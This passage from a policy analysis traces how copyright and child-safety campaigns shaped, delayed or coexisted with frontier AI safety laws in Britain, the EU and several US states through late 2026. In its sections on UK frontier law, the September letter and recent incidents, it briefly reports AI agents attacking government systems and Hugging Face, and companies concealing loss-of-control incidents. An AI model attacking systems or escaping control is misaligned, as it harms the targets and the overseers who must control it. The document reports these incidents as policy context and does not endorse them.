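Ministers reportedly feared a backlash from the new Trump administration and worried that the bill would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. Copyright was not among the reasons reported then. One source said officials had prepared a bill before Christmas, but a senior Labour source said there were still "no hard proposals" about what it would contain.

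The reported plan had changed by June. *UK delays AI bill at pivotal moment* (Hockley, 2025) cited reports that ministers now wanted a "comprehensive" bill that would include copyright rules for AI companies and would not be ready until the following summer. The article appeared as the Lords prepared to vote again on forcing developers to disclose their training data.

### The fight over training data

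In late 2024, the British government proposed a copyright exception that would let AI companies train on protected works unless the owners opted out. It preferred this option because it would bring British law closer to the EU's approach. Lewis Silkin's *Unfinished works* (2026) explains that creative industries strongly opposed the proposal, partly because there was no technical standard for opting out. For example, a photographer whose pictures appear on hundreds of other people's websites has no simple way to tell every developer not to train on them.

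Peers could not amend a consultation, so they amended the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which dealt mostly with other matters, such as digital identity checks. They repeatedly voted to require developers to tell copyright owners which works they had used for training. The Commons, where the government had a large majority, removed the requirement each time. The bill became law in June 2025 without it, although the government agreed to publish reports on copyright and AI. In March 2026 the government put off copyright reform again.

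Baroness Beeban Kidron, a former film director who founded the children's digital rights charity 5Rights, led the campaign in the Lords. She had spent years campaigning for children's online safety. Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* records that another peer, Viscount Colville, credited her with noticing a problem in the Online Safety Act that he feared the regulator had also missed.

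Kidron's work is a good example of how a campaigner can bring political allies and skills from one cause to another. When she took up copyright, she already had allies in the Lords and knew how to use government bills to force a debate. The disclosure rule she wanted would have applied directly to AI developers, including those that train frontier models, but it would not have provided the safety tests that the short bill promised.

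### Did copyright delay the frontier bill?

Adding copyright to the plan in 2025 probably made the frontier bill harder to pass. A short bill on model testing would have directly affected only a few companies, most of them American. A bill that also settled copyright would have had to satisfy musicians, publishers, broadcasters and AI developers, who had just spent months fighting each other. Ministers may also have worried that peers would try to attach training-data rules to even a short AI bill, as they had done with the data bill.

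If so, a campaign on a present harm helped delay frontier law. But the artists don't deserve all the blame, because Kidron and her allies wanted disclosure rules in the data bill immediately and had not asked ministers to postpone model testing. Ministers chose to combine the two subjects. By promising a comprehensive bill, they could also tell both artists and catastrophic-risk advocates that their concerns would be addressed later.

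Copyright is still unlikely to be the main cause. The bill had already slipped for other reasons before ministers reportedly decided to add copyright to it. When the government postponed copyright reform in March 2026, it could have gone back to the short bill but did not, which suggests that relations with Washington and the wish to attract AI companies mattered more. By then the government also had a new reason for caution, because AISI depended on American companies for early access to their models.

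### Copyright becomes an argument against a frontier law

At Labour's conference in autumn 2026, Narayan said Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence. He argued that the country lacked the energy and data centers to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He therefore saw no need to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*).

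John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, told Breese that Narayan was overstating the position. Developers may train on works they own or have licensed, but licensing enough of them is difficult and expensive. Training on other works can infringe copyright, but the owners usually have to sue, and the developer is unlikely to have committed a crime.

The law is weaker still against models trained abroad. In London, Getty Images sued Stability AI, which develops an image generator, but had to drop its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. The most advanced models used in Britain come mainly from American and Chinese companies. A British copyright rule could therefore keep a laboratory out of the country without making any of those models safer.

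Narayan's argument resembles Newsom's use of California's laws on present harms to justify vetoing SB 1047. Artists had defended existing copyright law to protect their work, and Narayan, a minister, then cited that law as a reason not to pass a frontier law. This is the clearest British evidence of substitution, but it is a single remark at a party conference, and his colleagues have mostly given other reasons.

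### Where frontier law stands in Britain

Pressure for a frontier law grew in late 2026, largely because AI agents from American companies had reportedly attacked government systems in several countries. In his October statement, Narayan announced that ministers would consider dealing with loss of control over AI through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which protects essential services such as hospitals and water supplies. He mentioned reporting of near misses as one possibility.

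The UK government tabled an amendment on October 19. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes a fairly modest aim, to understand how AI cybersecurity incidents happen and prevent repeats, with details to follow in secondary legislation. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, read the clause as giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Both could be right, since a broadly worded power can have a modest purpose. The secondary legislation would determine how much the power adds to frontier oversight. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments to the bill on November 24, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

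Six days before that debate, a cross-party committee of MPs concluded that Britain had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps, including:

- no legal power to obtain models for testing;
- no mandatory incident reporting;
- no power to restrict or stop a model's deployment;
- too few controls on models that companies use internally before release;
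- weak protection for whistleblowers.

The committee recommended several approaches, including a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm and a set of digital rights with remedies for individuals. A duty to prevent harm would resemble Britain's approach to online platforms in the Online Safety Act, so the Act may still influence frontier law as a model, even if Ofcom never inspects a frontier developer.

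On November 30 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). On December 6 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, nevertheless rejected a legal duty to have frontier models independently tested before release, according to Constantin's *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could’* (2026). Reynolds feared that Britain would lose access to the newest models, and said no single country could pass such a law. Officials also worried that AISI could lose its early access if Britain created a regulator.

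The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied that Parliament can still set terms for AI sold in Britain. The Online Safety Act partly supports him, because it applies to American platforms and they have stayed. But a platform that withdraws loses its British users, whereas a developer can refuse AISI early access to a model and still sell to the public. Reynolds's worry is therefore reasonable while testing remains voluntary, but less convincing as an objection to a law that would make access for testing a condition of sale, if the government were prepared to enforce it.

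### The EU puts copyright and safety in one code

The EU's AI Act already places legal duties on developers of general-purpose models. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice for meeting these duties. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to the most capable models, whose developers are asked to assess dangers such as loss of control and help with biological weapons.

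The code appeared two months late. Slaughter and May's *Mining the copyright chapter of the GPAI Code* attributes part of the delay to the difficulty of satisfying both developers and creative industries about copyright. The safety chapter was also late, so a dispute about a present harm briefly delayed guidance on catastrophic risk. The delay had little effect, because the Act's duties on developers of general-purpose models still began on schedule that August.

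Creators were still unhappy with the result. A coalition of authors, performers and other rightsholders had refused to support the third draft, claiming that it undermined the AI Act and violated EU law, according to STM's *Joint statement on the third draft*. On July 30, a similar coalition formally stated its dissatisfaction with the final code and related guidance in IFPI's *Joint statement by a broad coalition of rightsholders* (2025). The copy published by European Visual Artists (2025) calls the outcome "not a balanced compromise" but a missed opportunity to protect creators.

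Catastrophic-risk groups' views of the final code are less well documented. The most useful evidence of common ground comes from WITNESS, a human rights organization that works on video and technology. WITNESS's *The EU GPAI Code of Practice* reports that it joined other civil society groups in March 2025 in criticizing the third draft because it no longer required outside evaluation by default, defined systemic risk too narrowly, and weakened protection for creators. The same submission thus defended both artists' rights and closer inspection of powerful models. WITNESS saw some progress in the final version.

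Putting the subjects in separate chapters also let companies choose between them. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, complaining that the copyright provisions went too far. Companies that reject a chapter must still obey the AI Act and show their compliance in another way, but xAI's choice suggests that a developer may find safety procedures easier to accept than obligations to copyright owners. Similarly, California's developers became subject to SB 53 but not AB 412.

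### The 2026 amendments: later rules and a new ban

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to simplify the AI Act. After two failed rounds of negotiation, the Parliament and member states' governments agreed in May 2026 to postpone some duties and ban apps that create sexual images of real people without their consent. The Next Web's *Brussels strikes deal to thin out AI Act and outlaw nudification apps* describes the ban as an addition to a package meant to soften the law. The Parliament approved the deal in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026). Shumaker's *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that the governments gave final approval on June 29.

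The main delay affects "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in biometrics, critical infrastructure and hiring. Duties on stand-alone high-risk systems will begin in December 2027 instead of August 2026. The ban covers nudification apps and AI tools that produce child sexual abuse material. Michael McNamara, one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators, said the ban would take effect before the end of 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*.

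The amendments therefore paired delays with a popular new protection, the ban. It is less certain that the Parliament accepted the delays in exchange for it. In remarks published in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, McNamara called the ban a key part of the Parliament's negotiating mandate, so members could present the package as more than a concession to business. But he also defended the delays as a way to give companies legal certainty, and the Parliament might have accepted them without the ban.

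If this was a trade, the Parliament did not give up frontier oversight. The separate duties on developers of the most capable models had applied since August 2025, and the new dates for high-risk systems did not postpone them. The changes gave victims of sexual deepfakes a ban but made job applicants assessed by AI wait another 16 months for protection.

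## Have campaigns on present harms led to binding rules on frontier models?

Three American states have passed frontier AI laws: California (SB 53, September 2025), New York (the RAISE Act, December 2025) and Illinois (SB 315, July 2026). Neither Britain nor the US Congress has yet passed a comparable law. The Illinois law is the strictest of the three, although the performers, unions and parents campaigning on present harms were least visible there. One might expect the opposite if their campaigns built the capacity to regulate frontier AI.

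### Three similar laws

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, finds that all three states rely on transparency, published safety frameworks and incident reports. The institute considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. New York adjusted its law to match California's. In *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California* (2026), Phillips-Robins and Singer thought this convergence mattered more than the remaining differences.

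| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Required | Required | Required from 2028 |
| Reports of serious incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours | Required |
| Independent audit | None | Dropped during negotiations | Every year from 2028 |
| Official power to block a release | None | None | None |
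| Part played by present-harm groups | Helpful | Helpful, mainly before the signing | Little visible |

Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. These rules are binding, but each developer writes most of the standard it has to meet. A state can punish a company for breaking its promises but can do much less if the company promised very little. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) points out that some published plans contain phrases such as "we may also solicit external expert input", which no auditor could check.

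Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, defend this design as a way to avoid choosing between acting early, which may lock in bad rules, and waiting, which may leave the public exposed. SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices, but it makes them disclose evidence about those practices and gives officials some means of checking it. Later laws can then use what officials learn. The California governor's office (2025) notes that a state department must recommend updates to SB 53 every year. Singer and colleagues think California will need to strengthen the law, especially by improving outside evaluation and making sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

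### Who campaigned for them?

Two of SB 53's three sponsors, Encode and the Secure AI Project, work on frontier AI. The third, Economic Security California Action, welcomed the safety rules in *California Assembly Passes SB 53* (2025) but put more emphasis on CalCompute, the planned public computing cluster. Common Sense Media, SEIU California and the state labor federation also supported the bill.

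These groups broadened the coalition for SB 53 but probably did not decide the bill's outcome. The state Senate passed it on May 28, 2025, according to the California Legislature, three months before Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI. Newsom's experts had recommended much of the bill's approach, and Anthropic supported it.

The coalition also could not prevent late amendments that weakened the bill. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists amendments that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. Another amendment narrowed some categories of reportable incident to incidents that actually cause harm. Developers also no longer had to publish risk assessments of models they use internally, and instead had to give the state confidential summaries. For a company with $500 million in revenue,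 the new maximum penalty is 0.2% of one year's revenue. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, also before the Raine lawsuit. In December, more than 150 parents asked Governor Kathy Hochul to sign the bill without changes, but she signed it with much lower penalties and, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, without an audit requirement that the legislature had initially passed. The center describes months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry. The Tech Oversight Project credited parents with the law, and their campaign may well have made a veto harder.

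This is still the clearest American case of parents pressing a governor to sign a frontier AI law. Performers ran a similar campaign for SB 1047 a year earlier, with less success.

In Illinois, the debate was about catastrophic risk from the start. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project testified that three leading developers had found their own models could meaningfully help someone build a biological weapon, and OpenAI and Anthropic testified in support of the bill (Schweikert, 2026, *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*). Schweikert mentions no union, performers' organization or parents' group.

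The audits were the most disputed part of the bill. John Curran, the state Senate's Republican leader, complained that nothing in it would stop his next-door neighbor from being an auditor. Legislators then amended the bill to specify who could conduct an audit and what it should cover. The amendments, which drew on requests from Senate Republicans, the state emergency agency, the Secure AI Project and Anthropic, also delayed some duties by a year and made clear that the bill created no civil liability. The Senate passed the bill 52 to 5.

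The auditor only checks whether a developer has followed its own plan and need not judge whether the plan is any good. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor. Even so, this is more than California or New York requires. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) also notes stronger duties on companies to handle whistleblowers' internal reports.

Illinois's result counts against the idea that frontier laws need a broad popular campaign, though Illinois had advantages that the first two states lacked. Its legislators could copy a tested template, and by then two of the largest developers wanted states to adopt the same rules. OpenAI told legislators it hoped for a national standard focused on the most capable models and the worst harms. Developers' support can get a modest law passed quickly, but it may not extend to a stricter one. Jonathan Iwry, a researcher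 at the University of Pennsylvania, told Schweikert that the modest standards might become the long-term norm.

### Did children's laws crowd out frontier laws in California?

California's 2026 session is a useful test because the legislature passed many laws about children. Newsom signed 13 of them on September 10 (Wiener, 2026, *Newsom signed 13 new laws to protect kids from technology*). One was SB 1119, the chatbot law named after Adam Raine.

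The day before, he had signed two bills on outside evaluation of AI. According to CIO Dive, SB 813 sets out how independent organizations can assess AI systems and models, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting AI audits. Both bills could be used to check frontier models, though neither is limited to them.

Legislators did not delay or drop these bills to make room for children's bills, so the children's bills did not crowd them out. Newsom signed all of them in the same week.

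The bills may still have been weakened. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes a June version of SB 813 in which a seven-member commission, including a representative of workers, would have written standards for compliance with existing law and separate standards for identifying systems that went well beyond it. The signed law has no such commission. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes a voluntary framework under a state agency that will convene working groups.

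Competition from children's bills does not explain this well. The June version did not require any developer to undergo an assessment either, and it said that ignoring a standard would not by itself make a company liable. Technology trade associations opposed the bill, while AI safety groups supported it. Their conflict could have produced the same result in a session without any chatbot bills.

More worrying for frontier advocates, SB 1119 will require audits of companion chatbots, while no California law requires an audit of a frontier developer's safety plan. An independent auditor could check whether a company's chatbot flatters teenagers too much, with no equivalent check on whether its newest model can help make a pathogen. This fits the substitution argument, since legislators required audits for the more popular issue. It also fits Newsom's habit of waiting to see how a recent law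 works before adding to it, since SB 53 had been in force for less than a year.

The two causes did share some oversight rules, because AB 1405's standards for auditors should also apply to SB 1119's chatbot audits. Legislators also considered having one body work on both causes. Under the June version of SB 813, a proposed "e-Safety Advisory Commission" would have written the standards for AI audits as well, if the separate bill creating it became law. The final law did not include this provision.

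### The pattern in other states

In 2025, only California and New York enacted laws on companion chatbots, according to Tech Policy Press (2026). They were also the only states to enact laws on frontier models that year. Passing one kind of law therefore did not prevent a state from passing the other. This overlap doesn't establish a causal link, because both states have Democratic legislatures that were already interested in regulating technology.

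Chatbot laws then spread much faster than frontier laws. In the first half of 2026, another 14 states enacted companion-chatbot or similar laws. Republicans fully controlled eight of those state governments, and Democrats fully controlled the other six. Legislators had introduced more than 100 such bills. Illinois was the only state to add a frontier law in 2026, although CSIS also lists frontier bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. At least 11 of the 14 states therefore have a chatbot law but no frontier law.

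Those 11 states might be substituting chatbot laws for frontier laws, or they might never have considered a frontier law. Most have no leading AI developer, and their legislators may reasonably think that California's rules already cover the few companies involved. Chatbot laws have at least given Republican legislators experience of regulating AI companies. Their votes on frontier bills in 2027 will show whether that experience has made them more willing to regulate frontier models.

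### The letter of September 16

Twenty organizations wrote to Senate leaders on September 16, 2026, demanding binding rules on advanced AI. The letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), is good evidence of how far the alliance had progressed and who was missing from it.

Its signatories fall into three rough groups:

- **Frontier-safety organizations**, including the CAIS Action Fund, Encode, the Future of Life Institute, the Secure AI Project and the research group FAR.AI.
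- **Organizations concerned with children and families**: Common Sense Media, the youth group Design It For Us, and the conservative Institute for Family Studies.
- **Consumer, democracy and technology-policy groups**, including Consumer Reports, Common Cause, Public Citizen and the Tech Oversight Project.

They argued that AI companies had broken the public's trust by releasing products that endangered users and by concealing incidents in which they lost control of unreleased models. This argument connects the two causes because parents can provide evidence of the danger to users, and whistleblowers at AI labs can provide evidence of the concealed incidents. Both complaints lead to the conclusion that companies should not write their own safety rules.

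The signatories ranked frontier rules above whistleblower protections and further rules on children's chatbots, which they said "deserve Congress's attention". Children's organizations rarely sign a text that ranks their main issue below someone else's, but Common Sense Media had just won Adam's Law in California, which may have made the concession easier.

No labor union or performers' organization signed the letter, and neither did Parents RISE! or ParentsTogether Action. Opposition to frontier rules probably doesn't explain their absence, since SAG-AFTRA, the AFL-CIO Tech Institute and Parents RISE! had all endorsed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which goes much further by calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. Perhaps nobody asked them, or perhaps the organizers wanted a frontier safety letter from groups that regularly lobby on the issue. The letter also offered them very little,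 since it doesn't mention jobs, replicas or copyright.

Members are a large part of what unions could bring to a campaign for rules on frontier models, while the organizations that signed the letter mostly have staff and expertise. Senators could not tell from the letter whether nurses or actors cared about binding safety standards.

The letter was also less demanding than the Senate's draft in one respect. It called for more examination of models before deployment but did not explicitly call for a government power to stop a release, a power the senators were already discussing.

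### How the Senate talks stalled

The talks between Ted Cruz, John Thune and Amy Klobuchar had lost some time to children's bills. Cruz also cancelled the summer committee meeting on AI and gave child safety as his reason. His explanation is the most direct evidence of crowding out in Congress or the states, because he controlled the schedule.

It probably delayed the frontier bill by a few weeks. As of September 10, Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, still considered the bill the most likely vehicle for action that year. Stan reports that the draft would have applied to the most capable models, which in the United States meant those of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. A company whose model was blocked could have challenged the decision in federal court. The senators disagreed about who should run the safety tests, and Klobuchar wanted developers to work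 with government experts to verify and test their models.

Other obstacles soon became clear. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) describes the positions on September 15:

- President Trump had called the danger a "hoax" and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.
- The House speaker, Mike Johnson, said companies could regulate themselves and could slow down if they wanted to.
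- Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, was not part of the talks. She opposed a light-touch approach, and would not accept preemption of state laws in return for a weak federal standard.
- John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, saw no proposal that was going to get a vote, and pointed to a short calendar and other priorities.

Several other bills competed for support. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wanted the Energy Department to test advanced models for dangers such as loss of control. In the House, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed a "kill switch" for powerful models and authority for the Department of Homeland Security to order shutdowns. Senator John Kennedy proposed a milder version in which companies would control the switch. *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that Kennedy planned to ask the Senate to pass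 his bill without a vote because he thought a wider bill "would be impossible" before the elections.

On September 29, Cruz and Klobuchar said there would be no committee action before the elections. Cruz said that "we don’t yet have bipartisan agreement" and that he was frustrated by it, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

That explanation casts some doubt on the earlier one. If the senators could not agree in late September, after weeks of alarming news about AI, they had probably not agreed in July either. Putting child safety first may have been partly a convenient way to postpone a meeting that would have failed. If child safety had simply crowded out the other issue, it should also have made progress, but KOSA's supporters still expected trouble in the full Senate after the bill left Cruz's committee.

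Little had changed by the end of November. Faisal (2026), in *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights*, summarizes a New York Times report that efforts in both parties were gaining momentum but committees were fighting over jurisdiction. Senator Ruben Gallego had proposed a special committee on AI that could subpoena executives. On November 19, Senator John Hickenlooper asked the candidates for majority leader to put AI safety on their agenda from the first day. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had released a revised outline of their FRONTIER Act, which would create an Office of AI Security inside the Commerce Department.

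Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) expects the new Congress to take up copyright, children's safety, cyberattacks and superintelligence in January. Present harms and catastrophic risks will therefore compete again for the same committees' time, but without an election a few weeks away.

### Money and votes

The largest sums in the elections came from the technology industry. Leading the Future, a group of political committees that opposes most state regulation of AI, launched in August 2025 with commitments of more than $100 million. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act and later signed the September letter.

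Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards, was the other side's main response. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, helped found it, and Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026.

Frontier advocates' best-known source of campaign money is a company that the laws would regulate. This dependence is awkward, and critics, including on Bruce Schneier's blog, already regard the rival "safety" positions as marketing. Unions and parents can't match the money, but they can provide help that a donor can't. New York's labor federation endorsed Bores and could ask its members to campaign for him, and a bereaved parent is hard to dismiss as the agent of a rival laboratory. The two kinds of group therefore have complementary resources, although only Bores's campaign clearly brought them together.

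Some progressive groups tried to pressure politicians with threats. In October, *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (Gold, 2026) reported that Guardrails Action had warned politicians to commit to safety regulation or face "active, mobilized opposition". Such a warning works only if candidates believe voters will act on the issue. A Quinnipiac poll cited by Newsweek found that 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI and 74% did not trust the leaders of AI companies. Sanders said after the elections that AI had become a major campaign issue across the country.

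Neither the poll nor Sanders's impression shows that any candidate won or lost because of frontier AI. Voters who were angry about AI could have been thinking of data centers, layoffs or their children's phones.

### Is children's safety a cover?

Each side has accused the other of using child safety to advance a different goal. Child-safety advocates suspected that the White House and technology companies supported children's bills to get state laws preempted. *AI Policy Contagion*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that some states have paired children's online safety with frontier mandates to "get around Trump’s executive order", which promised to leave child-safety laws alone.

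The charge against the states has some logic, because a legislator who wants to defy the order would rather be seen protecting children than regulating the industry's biggest companies. But the tactic would not work very well legally, because the order's exception is for child safety and would not obviously protect a frontier provision in the same bill or package.

Illinois legislators were also fairly open about their aims. SB 315, one of eight AI bills, is explicitly about catastrophic risk. When an Associated Press reporter asked its sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, about Trump's threat to states, she answered, "we’re pretty independent", according to Fortune (2026).

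The same test, whether a child-safety measure stands on its own or comes with something its supporters did not ask for, can be applied to the companies and the White House. Eight Republican-controlled state governments passed chatbot laws in 2026 without attaching frontier duties, which is hard to explain if children were only a pretext for frontier regulation. The White House's June proposals came with preemption, and at least one conservative child-safety group said it would reject the package if that preemption was too broad. The present evidence gives more reason to suspect that child safety is being used to win federal preemption than to win frontier regulation.

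### Other explanations for progress

Campaigners often say the events of summer 2026 changed the politics of frontier AI. That summer, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and whistleblowers described other failures. The September letter cited "this summer’s wave of multi-agent AI incidents" as a reason for the Senate to act. McNerney mentioned new evidence of danger when Newsom signed SB 813.

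The incidents can't explain the three state laws. Two had already been enacted, and the Illinois Senate had voted on the third in May. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* makes the same point about auditing. It adds that Virginia had told a legislative commission to study how the state could license AI auditors. The incidents seem to have mattered more in Washington, where within a few months senators went from discussing children and artists to discussing biological and nuclear threats. The incidents were much like Birkland's focusing events, which speed up work already under way. Unlike a teenager's death, they also drew attention to the systems that frontier laws regulate.

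Company leaders were another cause. In a June essay quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared frontier models to airplanes. He wanted qualified outsiders to test them for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. He also wanted officials to be able to block or reverse the release of a model that failed. The committee's staff cited his change of position as evidence that the industry was moving toward mandatory evaluation.

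Such warnings can also help opponents of regulation. Johnson told worried executives that they were free to slow down on their own. Support from developers has so far produced laws that large developers can accept, and the provisions that other companies fought hardest, such as New York's audits, were often dropped.

Present-harm groups probably made their largest contribution by preventing a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. When the Senate removed it in July 2025, SB 53 had not yet passed the Assembly and the RAISE Act was waiting for Hochul's signature. Marsha Blackburn turned against the moratorium because of concerns about children and musicians. Had she kept to her compromise with Cruz, states could have passed frontier laws but might have been unable to enforce them for five years, and Illinois legislators might never have had a working example to copy.
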